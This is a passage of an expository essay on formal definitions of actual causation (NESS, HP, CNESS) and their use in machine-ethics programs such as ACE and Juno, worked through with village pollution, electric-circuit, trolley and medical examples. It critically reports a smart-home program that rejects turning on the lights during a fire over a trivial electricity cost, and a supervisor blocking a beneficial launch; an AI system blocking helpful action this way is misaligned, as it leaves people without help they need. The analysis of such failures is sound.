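- WM: there is wastewater from the medicine factory.
- B: the treatment plant is broken.
- L: the lake has reached the threshold.
- D: the village has no drinking water.

| Event | Kind | Occurs when | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker launch | Action | Its agent decides | WS |
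| Medicine launch | Action | Its agent decides | WM |
| Discharge | Exogenous | WS, or both WM and B | L |
| Waterworks failure | Exogenous | L | D |

The full model also includes a good effect of each launch, jobs in one case and doses of medicine in the other, which can be weighed later under a moral rule.

Two conventions largely determine what counts as a cause. First, only an event's *actual effects* count, so a discharge into a lake that has already reached the threshold changes nothing, just as pressing the switch of a light that is already on changes nothing. Second, for each fluent, a placeholder event at time −1 stands for whatever made it true or false before the story began. The cause of the broken treatment plant is one of these placeholders.

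### From the loss of water back to the launches

The central definition concerns a statement F about fluents that is true at time t. A set of events C is a sufficient set of *direct NESS-causes* of F if there is a set of fluent values W, called the backing, that meets four conditions. In the notation, ⊨ means "makes true" and ▷ means "after these events occur":

- Sufficiency: W ⊨ F, and no smaller part of W makes F true.
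- Weak necessity: W divides into parts W₁, …, Wₖ, each with its own time tᵢ. The events of C at that time, written C(tᵢ), make the part true, so S(tᵢ) ▷ C(tᵢ) ⊨ Wᵢ, and no smaller group of them does.
- Persistence: each part Wᵢ stays true from just after tᵢ until t.
- Nothing extra: C contains only the events used in this way.

An event is a direct NESS-cause of F if it belongs to at least one such set.

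In "no smaller group", the smaller group can be empty, so if part of the backing was already true at tᵢ, nothing at tᵢ can be its cause. For a single fluent, the definition therefore picks out whatever last made it true. For "X and Y", it picks out whatever last made X true and whatever last made Y true. For "X or Y", each alternative that holds provides its own backing, which is how the definition represents overdetermination.

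Direct causes are often exogenous events, which are of little use to a program that judges decisions. The definition of a *NESS-cause* therefore allows one to work backwards, repeatedly replacing exogenous events in C with the NESS-causes of their triggering conditions until only agents' actions and placeholders remain. An *actual cause* of an event is a NESS-cause of that event's triggering condition.

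The simultaneous launch gives this trace, leaving out the jobs and the medicine:

| Time | Fluents that are true | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | Speaker launch, medicine launch |
| 1 | B, WS, WM | Discharge |
| 2 | B, WS, WM, L | Waterworks failure |
| 3 | B, WS, WM, L, D | |

Strictly, a second discharge should occur at time 2, because the wastewater is still there. Sarmiento and colleagues leave it out of their trace, and it would change nothing, since L is already true. The program works back from the harm as follows:

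1. D is true at time 3 and was false at time 2. The waterworks failure made it true, so the failure is its direct NESS-cause.
2. The failure is an exogenous event with the triggering condition L. L was false at time 1, and the discharge at time 1 made it true.
3. The discharge is also exogenous. Its condition, "WS, or both WM and B", held at time 1 in two minimal ways, so there are two backings: {WS} and {WM, B}.
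4. The speaker launch made WS true. The medicine launch made WM true, and the placeholder at time −1 made B true. The chain ends there.

The loss of water therefore has two sufficient sets. One contains only the speaker launch, and the other contains the medicine launch and the placeholder for the broken plant. Sarmiento and colleagues instead list a single set with all three events. That conflicts with their own minimality clause, because the speaker launch alone makes WS true. They do keep such sets separate in another example, about an electrical circuit.

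The slip doesn't change which events count as causes, but the merged set describes a different case. If each discharge had brought the lake only halfway to the threshold, the harm would have required both launches and the broken plant, and the definition would have yielded exactly that one set of three. Under this definition, keeping the sets separate is the only way to tell a harm that needed both factories from a harm that needed only one. Halpern's modified definition marks the same difference by distinguishing causes from parts of causes.

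When the speaker factory launches first, the discharge at time 1 makes L true while the medicine factory is still starting up. The medicine launch is an actual cause of a second discharge at time 2. But that discharge has no actual effect, because the lake has already reached the threshold, so no causal chain leads from the medicine launch to the waterworks failure. Only the speaker launch and its consequences count as causes of the harm. The rule about actual effects adds the condition missing from the informal version of the test. Unlike the HP definition, it does not rely on a history that the model rules out.

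### Four agents and an electric shock

The circuit example is inspired by Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment on obedience. A person is strapped to electrodes connected to a voltage source and three parallel switches. Current flows if the source is on and at least one switch is closed. Four agents each control one component. At the start, switch 1 is closed, the other two are open, and the source is off. At time 0, one agent opens switch 1 while another closes switch 2. At time 1, a third agent closes switch 3 while the fourth turns on the source. At time 2, the person gets a shock.

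The shock has two minimal backings, switch 2 with the source and switch 3 with the source. Closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the source are therefore all causes under the definition. Switch 1 did not contribute because it was open when the current flowed.

Batusov and Soutchanski's approach would give a different answer, according to Sarmiento and colleagues. It starts with turning on the source, the action that made the outcome true, and then looks for what met the other requirement, that at least one switch was closed. Because at least one switch had been closed all along, first switch 1 and then switch 2, the approach traces this condition to the starting position of switch 1. That starting position and turning on the source are both *achievement causes* of the shock. Closing switch 2 is only a *maintenance cause*, which protects an effect already achieved from something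 that threatens to undo it. *Logical Foundations for Actual Causality*, a set of seminar slides by Batusov and Soutchanski (2019), lists achievement causes, maintenance causes and actual cause as separate items. The comparison leaves out switch 3 because Batusov and Soutchanski's definitions don't cover simultaneous actions.

Sarmiento and colleagues find it unacceptable to name switch 1 as a cause, and they seem right if the question is who harmed the strapped person, because whoever left that switch closed contributed nothing to the shock. The verdict also depends on how the story is modelled. The situation calculus takes one action at a time, so a modeller has to decide whether switch 1 opened before or after switch 2 closed. If it opened first, all three switches were briefly open, and closing switch 2 becomes an achievement cause. The second agent's role therefore depends on an order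 that the story doesn't give.

Sarmiento and colleagues also considered leaving out switch 3, since switch 2 was already closed when the third agent acted. They kept switch 3 because both switches were closed when the current flowed, and they argue that excusing the third agent for acting later is a policy choice that belongs to the proximate-cause inquiry.

### Turning the definition into a program

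Sarmiento and colleagues implemented the definition in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. The programmer writes facts and if-then rules, and a solver computes the answer sets, which are sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules and contain only what the rules support. A rule can rely on the absence of a conclusion. For example, a fluent stays true at the next step if the solver can't derive that an event ended it. New information can therefore overturn an earlier conclusion. The researchers chose this kind of programming partly because ethical reasoning has to handle conflicting norms.

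The program has four parts. The first describes the context, which consists of the fluents, the events and the starting state. The second gives the scenario, meaning which agent acts when. The third computes the trace, and the fourth finds the causes. Only the context and the scenario change from one problem to the next, so a programmer can move from the village to the circuit without changing the causal rules.

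There are few of those rules, and most are short. One reads:

`direct_ness(o(E,T), h(F,T+1)) :- initiated(E,F,T).`

The sign `:-` means "if". The rule makes an event E at time T a direct NESS-cause of fluent F at the next step if E changed F from false to true. Another rule carries this relation forward for as long as F stays true. Compound statements deliberately have no such rule. For example, if switch 1 had been closed and the source on from the beginning, current would have flowed throughout, and carrying the cause of "current flows" forward would attribute the shock at time 2 to a switch that had since been opened. Further rules link an exogenous event to the causes of its triggering condition, which extends the chain back to the agents' actions.

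Three theorems, one each for direct NESS-causes, NESS-causes and actual causes, show that the program derives only causes that meet the definition (soundness) and derives all of them (completeness). The theorems apply to statements that are neither always true nor always false and are written as a list of alternatives, each a combination of fluent values, with none redundant. The discharge condition in the village case has this form.

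This guarantee is useful for a component that other software will rely on. If the program gives an odd result, the fault lies in the definition or the description of the case, not in the translation between them. The appendix appears to contain an example of a faulty description. In the code for the staggered launch, the medicine factory launches at time 0 and the speaker factory at time 1, which reverses their order in the story. Given that input, the program would correctly name the medicine launch as the cause.

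The theorems also concern single events, not sets. The program lists the speaker launch, the medicine launch and the broken plant as causes but doesn't group them into sufficient sets. Its list would be the same if each discharge had brought the lake only halfway to the threshold. The program therefore doesn't provide enough information for a moral rule that distinguishes joint harms from duplicated ones.

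### Two other formal versions of NESS

Sarmiento and colleagues cite two recent attempts to formalise NESS as successes. Bochman (2018), in *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting*, defined actual causation in the causal calculus, a logic whose rules state what causes what. Beckers used structural equations, and rejects Bochman's version as a reading of Wright. Beckers objects that a cause of a cause is always a cause for Wright, which Bochman's definition doesn't guarantee. Under Bochman's definition, an event can also fail to be a cause of an outcome that would not have occurred but for that event.

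Beckers also finds fault with earlier attempts to formalize the legal test. Under Baldwin and Neufeld's 2004 definition, rewriting an equation in a logically equivalent form can change the verdict. Halpern's 2008 version fails in a story about an assassin in training whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. When the trainee doesn't fire and the supervisor does, the supervisor's shot does not count as a cause of the death.

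In correspondence with Beckers, Wright described himself as "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation" and doubtful about formal accounts built on structural equations. Beckers replies that the equations don't commit anyone to a counterfactual definition. An equation such as D = PS or PM can state two causal laws, one for each factory. An event is a direct NESS-cause if it and some other actual values together guarantee the outcome through that equation, but those other values alone don't. A NESS-cause is the start of a chain of direct NESS-causes.

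On this reading, NESS and the HP definition differ in cases where something was present but played no part in the outcome. Suppose a lamp burns if its switch is on and the mains is live, or if a battery powers it, which happens only when the mains is dead. The mains is dead, the switch is on, and the lamp is burning on the battery. Using a case with the same equations, Beckers shows that the switch is a cause under the 2005 HP definition. It isn't a NESS-cause, because it wasn't a necessary part of any set of conditions that was actually sufficient.

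But chains also create problems. In Hall's story about Billy and the two doctors, Monday's treatment is a NESS-cause of Billy's survival because it led to the absence of a fatal second dose. Beckers uses equations with this structure to prove that NESS has no counterfactual requirement.

The five-variable model of the village gives an even stranger result if only the medicine factory launches, because it then counts the speaker factory's idleness as a cause of the village losing its water. In that model, the medicine factory's wastewater brings the lake to the threshold only if the speaker factory's has not, so the idleness is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Beckers points out the same problem in the rock-throwing example, where Suzy's *not* throwing would count as a cause of the bottle shattering, and calls it unacceptable. The action language of Sarmiento and colleagues avoids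 this result in the village case because the discharge condition doesn't include the speaker factory's idleness.

Beckers addresses this by adding a counterfactual condition. An earlier definition, which he developed with Joost Vennekens, required that the alternative to the act would not also have been a NESS-cause of the outcome. This is too strict for the staggered launch, where the speaker factory's launch would not count as a cause because staying idle would also have been a NESS-cause of the same harm. Under the counterfactual NESS (CNESS) definition, an act that is a NESS-cause of an outcome along a path of intermediate variables counts as a cause if some alternative to it would not have been a NESS-cause along that path or any part of it.

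The speaker launch is a cause because it worked through one variable, DS, while the factory's idleness would have worked through a longer path, DS and then DM. When the factory really is idle, its idleness is not a cause, because launching would have caused the harm through DS, which is only part of the path that the idleness took. Monday's doctor is not a cause either, because leaving Billy untreated would have kept him alive more directly. When both factories launch simultaneously, both remain causes.

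CNESS gives better verdicts in these cases, but it depends more on the choice of variables. For example, a worker might turn a valve so that waste flows through the left pipe instead of the right one, when both pipes lead to the lake. Turning the valve is a NESS-cause of the pollution, but whether it is a CNESS-cause depends on the model. If the equation for the lake depends directly on the valve, turning it is not a cause, because the other setting would have polluted the lake just as directly. If the model has a variable for the flow in each pipe, turning the valve is a cause, because the two settings affect the lake along different paths.

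### What the modeller still has to decide

Sarmiento and colleagues present their inquiry as factual and independent of policy choices. This is largely true once the trace is fixed, because nobody has to choose which contingencies to consider and everything in the calculation actually happened. But some choices made in writing the model that produces the trace change the verdict.

The length of a time step is one modeling choice that can change which factories count as causes. The factories in the staggered version launch a few hours apart. With hourly steps, the speaker factory launches first and is the only polluter to cause the harm, but with daily steps, both launches fall at the same time point and both count as causes. There is at least a good argument for the finer model, since it includes the order of the launches, a relevant fact that the coarser model leaves out.

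The choice of fluents is harder to settle, and it affects what counts as a cause. Closing switch 3 counts as a cause of the shock even though switch 2 was already closed, because each switch has its own fluent. The medicine launch doesn't count as a cause of the harm, because the two factories share one fluent and the lake was already dirty.

Suppose the waterworks is shut over a weekend, both factories pollute the lake one after the other, and the waterworks fails when pumping starts on Monday. With the single fluent L, the medicine discharge had no actual effect, so only the speaker factory is to blame. Another modeller might use two fluents, one for "enough speaker waste in the lake" and one for "enough medicine waste in the lake". On Monday both are true, and each is enough for the failure once pumping begins. Both launches are then causes, just like closing switches 2 and 3. The two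 models predict the same failure. Sarmiento and colleagues say that order of arrival belongs to the proximate-cause inquiry, but with the single fluent, that order already determines which launch is a cause.

Another disputable choice in the definition is the rule that an agent's action ends the chain. In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, someone leaves a door open and a burglar then decides to rob the house. They would say that the careless person *enabled* the robbery but did not cause it, and they leave defining enabling to future work. On the plain wording of Wright's test, however, the open door looks like a cause, because it was a necessary element of a set of conditions, including the burglar's decision, that was sufficient for the robbery. Whether the burglar's free choice excuses the careless person seems to be a question for the proximate-cause inquiry, where Wright puts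 considerations that limit liability.

Work in the situation calculus draws this distinction differently. Khan and Soutchanski's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes* restates achievement causes in terms close to Mackie's and illustrates them with a connected car. One hacker takes over the car remotely, and the owner's side recovers it and installs a security patch. Someone then drives the car to an intersection, where a second hacker takes it over by intercepting the key-fob signal. The second hacker erases the patch, and the first attacks again when the car is already hacked.

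Khan and Soutchanski name two causes of the car's final hacked state, the drive to the intersection and the key-fob attack. The first remote attack doesn't count because its effect didn't last, and the second doesn't because the key-fob attack had preempted it. Sarmiento and colleagues' definition would also exclude both remote attacks, but it would exclude the drive too, since the key-fob attack was an agent's action and ends the causal chain. A program that assesses conduct would therefore treat the driver as having contributed to the hack only under Khan and Soutchanski's account.

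Omissions raise a similar problem. Wright explains in a later article, *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, that an omission usually contributes to a result through the failure of a process that would have prevented it. The broken treatment plant fits this description well, but the village model represents the cause of the breakdown as a placeholder at time −1, with no agent attached. If a maintenance company ignored the fault for three weeks, the program can't identify the company unless the modeller starts the story earlier and includes the neglect.

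In the abstract of *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), Wright writes that the normative questions of wrongful conduct and legal injury "precede and frame" the causal inquiry. A court can settle what counts as the injury before anyone looks for its causes. In a machine, the programmer settles much of this by choosing the fluents. The village model has a fluent for the loss of drinking water but none for dead fish. In both versions of the story, the lake ends at twice the threshold. If the fish could have survived the first discharge but not the second, the medicine launch would have caused a harm that the program cannot detect.

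## From causes to a verdict on whether an action is permissible

Finding the causes of a harm isn't enough for a program to determine whether anyone acted wrongly. After a simultaneous launch, the medicine factory's launch is a cause of both the village losing its water and patients getting the medicine that keeps them alive. The program also needs values for these results and a rule that turns the values into a verdict.

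Some early programs avoided the problem by relying on labels supplied by the programmer. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, criticise one such program, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, which covers two versions of the trolley problem. In one, the agent diverts the trolley with a switch, and in the other, the agent pushes an onlooker off a bridge so that their body stops the trolley. The programmer labelled the death in the bridge version an intentional killing and the one in the switch version unintentional, and a rule forbade intentional killing. The verdicts match most people's intuitions, but only because the programmer had already decided which killing was intentional.

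### The ACE framework

In 2017, Berreby and colleagues divided the work of judging an action among four models:

- The action model takes the starting state, the definitions of events and the agent's actions, and computes the trace.
- The causal model takes the trace and the definitions of events, and works out which events are consequences of which.
- The model of the Good takes a list of values or rights, with weights, and works out how good or bad each event is.
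- The model of the Right takes the causal relations and, for rules that weigh results, the assessments of good and bad. For each moral rule, it returns a verdict of permissible or impermissible.

The first two models contain no ethics. A purely deontological rule does not need the model of the Good, but every rule in the framework uses the causal model. Even the ban on killing uses it, because the ban forbids any action that *causes* a killing.

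To weigh an event, the program multiplies the number of affected people by a weight for their group and by a weight for the value or right at stake. It then subtracts the bad totals from the good ones. Berreby and her co-authors admit that choosing the weights is not trivial and present their method as one of many.

The framework later became known as ACE, for Action-Causality-Ethics. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) applies the moral rules to plans as well as single actions, and specifies what information each rule needs beyond the factual account of events. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts* (2022), Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues use ACE as an ethical supervisor, a component that checks an agent's possible actions against moral rules. Their version of the NESS test belongs in ACE's causal module.

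Replacing that one module can reverse a verdict. In the village case, we can assign invented values of +8 to the medicine, +3 to the jobs at the speaker factory, and −15 to the lost water. The 2017 causal model counts a fluent as a consequence of an event if the event occurred, the fluent is among its listed effects, and the fluent holds afterwards. If the speaker factory launches first, the medicine factory's discharge still meets all three conditions, even though the lake is already dirty. Automatic events in that model recur for as long as their conditions hold, so the waterworks failure recurs after the second discharge and counts as one of its consequences. The medicine launch therefore scores 8 − 15 = −7. Sarmiento and colleagues count only effects that changed something, so in their model the launch causes only the medicine and scores +8. A rule against actions with negative scores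 would forbid the launch under the 2017 model but allow it under theirs.

### Moral rules that use causes

Sarmiento and colleagues list the rules that researchers have formalised. Six of them depend on what an action causes:

- Benefits against costs: an action is impermissible if its bad consequences outweigh its good ones.
- Least bad consequence: an action is impermissible if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of another available action.
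- Pareto: an action is impermissible if another action has better good consequences or less serious bad ones.
- Act utilitarianism: an action is impermissible if another action has better consequences overall.
- Kant's end-in-itself formula: an action is impermissible if it has consequences that involve a person and are not the aim of the action.
- Double effect: an action is impermissible if it is bad in itself, if a bad consequence is a means to a good one, if the agent intends a bad consequence, or if the bad consequences outweigh the good.

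When the launches are simultaneous, the Pareto rule taken literally would forbid the medicine factory to launch, because staying idle does less harm, and would also forbid it to stay idle, because launching produces more good. The usual Pareto principle would permit both options, because it excludes an option only if an alternative is better in one respect and no worse in the other.

If the speaker factory launches first, the other five rules all permit the medicine launch, provided that idleness counts as causing nothing. If both factories launch at once, all five forbid it. Double effect forbids it only because of the weighing condition, since the lost water is not a means to making medicine and the factory's agent doesn't intend it. If the lost water were worth −6 instead of −15, double effect would permit the launch.

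Berreby and colleagues tested their version of the rules on a doctor who must choose among three experimental treatments. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The remaining patients are unchanged. But 30 of Gamma's cures depend on organs transplanted from the 30 patients it kills. In the first run, the doctor values helpfulness, so each cure counts as +1, each death as −1 and each unchanged patient as 0:

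| Rule | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits against costs | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Least bad consequence | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Act utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| End in itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

Gamma has the highest total, 20 against 5 for Beta and −5 for Alpha, but the doctrine of double effect forbids it because the deaths supply the organs. The program derives from the chain of events that the deaths are a means, so nobody has to label them as such.

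In a second run, the doctor values the right to life instead of helpfulness, and the act-utilitarian choice changes from Gamma to Alpha. In this theory of the Good, any event that involves people and doesn't violate that right counts as good, so unchanged patients score the same as cured ones. Alpha then scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, against 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. By this scoring, a sugar pill with no effect would get 100, more than any of the three. The consequences derived from the causal model are the same in both runs, so the odd result comes entirely from the values.

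The end-in-itself rule is too strict for a different reason. Kant objected to using people merely as a means, and the patients whom Alpha kills aren't a means to anything. The program forbids Alpha anyway, because it treats every unintended effect on a person as a violation. The code counts even a patient's condition staying the same as such an effect, so the rule would forbid a harmless treatment that left one patient uncured. The causal model distinguishes means from side effects, but the end-in-itself rule, unlike the double effect rule, doesn't use that distinction.

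Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier define an ethical dilemma as a situation in which any decision overrides one of our principles. The doctor faces a dilemma if the ban on killing is among her principles, because all three treatments kill. The framework gives a separate verdict for each rule but does not determine which rule should prevail.

### Double effect and a smart home on fire

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), which Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel presented in 2017, also checks actions against several moral rules, but it uses the but-for test for causation. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes Juno, which re-implements HERA in a framework that supports formal verification, the use of logic to check that a system always has a required property.

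Juno permits an action under double effect if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself isn't bad.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one of its intended consequences is good.
4. No bad consequence causes a good one.
5. The values of all the consequences that hold add up to more than zero.

Dennis and Fisher applied these conditions to a smart home that controls its own lights. A fire breaks out at night, and the occupants can't find their way out in the dark. The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Getting the people to safety is worth +10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because they use electricity. Turning on the lights and evacuating gives a total of +9, but the program rejected that option.

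The refusal follows from condition 4. People need the lights on to see, and they need to see to leave. Having the lights on is therefore a bad consequence that causes a good one. The program treats a trivial electricity cost as it would treat the onlooker's death in the bridge version of the trolley problem.

Dennis and Fisher came to favour attaching the negative value to electricity consumption instead of to the lights being on. If electricity consumption is a separate result of the lights being on, it is a side effect and not a means to safety. This also solves a problem with condition 2, because in their simplified model the home intends the lights to be on, and that fact has the negative value. Condition 3 would still need attention, because the model lists leaving the house as the intended result of the evacuation but attaches the +10 to being safe.

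This repair moves the −1 in the model without changing the physical facts, and the verdict on the evacuation depends on where the −1 is placed. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that asking users to approve a system's values is not enough. Many people could agree with every line of this model and miss that the home will leave them in a fire. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking specific requirements, such as that the home always evacuates its occupants when there is a fire, day or night.

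One could also object that the doctrine was meant for evils such as a death, not for harms this small. A program that applies it to everything assigned a negative number will forbid many ordinary precautions. A threshold for what counts as an evil would let the home turn on its lights, but somebody would have to choose it.

The but-for test can also make condition 4 too lenient. Suppose the hospital in the Gamma case has 30 organs in storage that surgeons would have used if nobody had died, but they use organs from the dead patients instead. The cures no longer depend on the deaths, so a but-for test doesn't count the deaths as a means, and condition 4 doesn't forbid the action. The NESS test still counts the deaths as a means, because the transplanted organs came from the dead patients. If the doctrine is about how an agent actually achieves a good result, an unused backup shouldn't change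 the verdict.

Condition 5 adds up everything that holds, without testing who or what caused it. Suppose the medicine factory's agent uses Juno while the speaker factory's launch is part of the background. The total is −4 if the medicine factory launches (8 + 3 − 15) and −12 if it doesn't. Both totals are negative, so Juno forbids both options, even if the speaker factory launched hours earlier and the medicine factory can no longer affect the water supply.

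### Saving people who were alive all along

The NESS definition for action languages treats whatever last made a fluent true as its cause. In the trolley problem, this means the switch does not count as a cause of the survival of the five people on the main track. They are alive at the end because they were alive at the start and nothing changed that, so the only cause of their survival is the placeholder event for the initial state. The person on the side track dies, and the program traces that death back to the switch.

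A program that counts only what an action causes would therefore count the one death but not the five lives saved. The 2017 version of the rule of benefits against costs adds up only caused events, so it would forbid this rescue and any other that causes harm. The problem doesn't appear in the doctor case because a cure is something that happens to a patient, so the program can find its cause.

Rescue requires a further relation, prevention, and Berreby and colleagues had already defined one in 2015. One event prevents another if it meets three conditions:

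- It ends a fluent that the other event needs, either directly or further back in the chain leading to it.
- All the other event's remaining preconditions hold.
- The other event doesn't occur.

The switch takes the trolley off the main track. The five are still standing there, so everything else needed for the crash is in place, but the crash doesn't happen. The switch therefore prevents it. The second condition stops the program from crediting people with averting harms that weren't going to happen, as when a driver brakes on an empty road.

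Once the program can represent prevention, it can distinguish the two trolley cases. When the agent pushes the onlooker, the crash that kills the onlooker stops the trolley and so prevents the crash that would have killed the five. The program forbids the push because a bad event is the means of preventing a worse one. When the agent uses the switch, the switch prevents the crash on the main track and the death on the side track does not contribute to preventing it, so the program permits the action. If the five are on the side track and the one is on the main track, the program forbids using the switch because the harm outweighs the good.

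Berreby and her co-authors wrote four rules for the means condition. Two cover a bad event that causes a good one or prevents another bad one. The other two cover agents who achieve a good result by preventing something good. As written, these last two can never apply, because they require the prevented event to have effects of its own, and in this program only events that occur have effects. If a dispatcher stops an ambulance from reaching one patient so that it is free to save five, neither rule would classify the lost rescue as a means.

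The requirement that all other preconditions hold also brings back the weakness of the but-for test. Suppose only the medicine factory is about to pollute the lake. At the same moment, one worker gets the treatment plant running and another stops the flow of wastewater. Either action alone would have saved the village's water. But when the program checks the first worker, it finds that the wastewater, another precondition of the discharge, is also missing, so it concludes that this worker prevented nothing. It reaches the same conclusion about the second worker because the treatment plant is running. Neither worker gets credit for saving the water, just as the but-for test blamed neither factory when both acted at once.

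### Failing to act and making it possible for others to act

People can also be at fault for what they didn't do, such as failing to save a drowning child. In their 2018 paper, Berreby and colleagues treat omissions as events. An agent omits an action if the action was possible at that moment, the agent didn't perform it, and no event with higher priority ruled it out. An omission leaves the state of the world unchanged, but the causal model gives it the opposite effects of the omitted action, so failing to turn off a light counts as a cause of the light still being on.

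This would help with the maintenance company that ignored the broken treatment plant, which the NESS model of the village can't identify. If repair was a possible action, the company's failure to do it becomes a cause of the plant staying broken, and the program can trace the lost water to that failure. But the same holds for anyone else who could have repaired the plant. Berreby and her co-authors accept that a single failure to act involves very many omissions, one for each thing the person could have done. To single out the company, the program needs to be told whose job the repair was, because the causal model can't supply facts about duties.

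The 2018 paper also defines enabling, the relation that Sarmiento and colleagues left to future work in their example of a careless person who leaves a door open for a burglar. An event *causes* an automatic event but only *enables* another agent's action or omission. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, then John enabled Pat's action and Pat caused the harm. Similarly, an event *prevents* an automatic event from happening, and *excludes* an action by removing the agent's opportunity to perform it.

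In the program, enabling an action that causes harm doesn't count as causing the harm, so John is not a cause of Sam's injury. Legal philosophers disagree about whether it should count. Michael Moore denies that someone who merely enables another's wrong has caused the resulting evil, while John Gardner holds that complicity in a wrong is a way of causing it. One extra rule would make the program treat such enabling as causing harm. Leaving that rule out favours Moore's view, so a programmer can't avoid the dispute by omitting it.

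### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Berreby and colleagues keep counterfactual questions out of their definition of cause and ask them afterwards. Once the program has found that a person's action or omission led to an outcome, it tests that link in four ways:

- Simple counterfactual validity: if the agent had chosen differently and everyone else had acted as they did, as far as still possible, would the outcome have failed to occur?
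- Criticality, also called cruciality: was this choice the only way the outcome could have come about?
- Extrinsic necessity: without this choice, would the outcome have occurred whatever anyone did?
- Elicited necessity: given this choice, was the outcome certain whatever anyone did later?

For the simple counterfactual test, the program reverses one choice and reruns the history. For the criticality, elicited necessity and extrinsic necessity tests, it has to simulate every possible combination of choices from that point on. A positive answer to the extrinsic necessity test tends to reduce responsibility, while positive answers to the other three tend to increase it.

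In an example of elicited necessity, a cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can get into the kitchen to turn it off. Her choice makes the fire that follows unavoidable. In another version, she expects the baker on the next shift to turn the oven off, but the baker doesn't show up. The chain of events is much the same, but the baker could still have prevented the fire.

The questions separate two meanings of the factories' defence that the village would have lost its water anyway. Berreby and her co-authors leave overdetermination to future work, and their simulations allow only one choice at a time, but their definitions can be applied by hand to the simultaneous launch. The medicine launch fails both the simple test and the but-for test, and it isn't critical. But the harm wasn't extrinsically necessary, because the speaker factory's agent could also have stayed idle.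 If nobody could have stopped the wastewater afterwards, the medicine launch made the harm unavoidable.

So the defence is true only if the speaker factory's launch is taken as fixed rather than treated as a choice. Berreby and her co-authors consider an agent more responsible in a case like this, where its own choice makes an avoidable harm unavoidable. If the other source of pollution had been a landslide that nobody could stop, the harm would have been extrinsically necessary and the medicine factory's responsibility would have been weaker.

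Their own examples don't always respect this distinction. They illustrate extrinsic necessity with someone who takes money from the floor that another person would otherwise have taken. Under the formal definition, that theft was not necessary, because the other person could have left the money alone. The definition seems better than the example here. They also discuss a gang member who says another member would otherwise have carried out the murder, and they still think it right to condemn him.

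### Comparing totals instead of tracing causes

A consequentialist could skip the causal analysis and compare the final states of the options. Some programs do roughly this. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, judge an action by whether the resulting state fits the agent's values better than the state before it. The resulting state need not be the best available. The test compares only the contents of the states, so it doesn't depend on who caused what.

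The village has four possible totals:

| | Speaker factory launches | Speaker factory stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine factory launches | −4 | −7 |
| Medicine factory stays idle | −12 | 0 |

Suppose both factories are about to launch together, and the medicine factory's agent can't influence the other. If the medicine factory launches, the total rises from −12 to −4. But the consequences its launch causes add up to −7, so the rule of benefits against costs forbids it. If the agent obeys, nobody is better off, because the village still loses its water and the patients also lose their medicine. Here the consequentialist has the stronger case, and a supervisor that blocked the launch would be hard to defend to the patients.

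The act utilitarianism that Berreby and colleagues encoded would block it too. Their program adds up the consequences that each action causes and compares those sums, rather than total outcomes. Here the sums are −7 for launching and 0 for staying idle, if idleness causes nothing. The two methods agree in most cases, but with overdetermination the encoded rule no longer matches act utilitarianism.

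When both agents compare totals, they can each follow act utilitarianism correctly and still produce a worse result than they could have achieved together. If each expects the other to launch, each does best by launching too, because the total is −4 with both factories, −7 without the speaker factory and −12 without the medicine factory. Yet the total would be 0 if neither launched, as the rule of benefits against costs requires.

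That success is partly luck. The causal rule counts the whole −15 against each factory, so the two scores add up to −19 when the real total is −4. If the medicine were worth +14 instead of +8, launching both factories would give +2, the best of the four totals. The rule would still forbid both launches, because the medicine factory would score −1 and the speaker factory −12, leaving the village with 0.

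Splitting the harm between the two launches doesn't solve the problem. With the original values and half the harm assigned to each, the medicine launch scores +0.5 and the speaker launch −4.5, so the rule permits only the medicine launch. But if only the medicine factory launches, the total is −7, which is worse than the −4 if both launch.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of accounting in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes is to credit each person with a share of what a group achieves. In his example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people on your own while somebody else takes your place. Your share of the hundred would be twenty-five, so by this rule you should stand on the platform. But then the ten would die,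 and the miners would have been saved without you. Parfit concludes that you should ask what difference your act makes.

But Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither act makes him worse off. Parfit holds that each act may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm him. These are the acts of the smallest group of people who would have spared him if they had all acted differently. In the village, that group is the two factories, which together could have achieved 0 instead of −4.

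A consequentialist can therefore explain what went wrong without calling either launch a cause by itself. Parfit's test applies a but-for test to several people at once. It resembles Halpern's modified definition, under which the two simultaneous launches are a joint cause. Unlike Halpern's definition, Parfit's test still picks out both factories when the speaker factory launches hours ahead, because stopping only one of them still wouldn't save the water. The difference may not matter to someone deciding what the factories should do, since the four totals are the same in both versions.

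The group test gives less guidance when one member won't cooperate. If the speaker factory will launch regardless, the total can't be 0, and it will be −12 if the medicine factory doesn't launch too. If the medicine factory's agent is unsure what the other will do, it can weight the totals by their probabilities. With these values, its launch improves the expected total only if the chance of a speaker launch is above 7 in 15, or about 47%. The speaker factory's launch adds less benefit, so it improves the expected total only if the chance of a medicine launch is above 80%.

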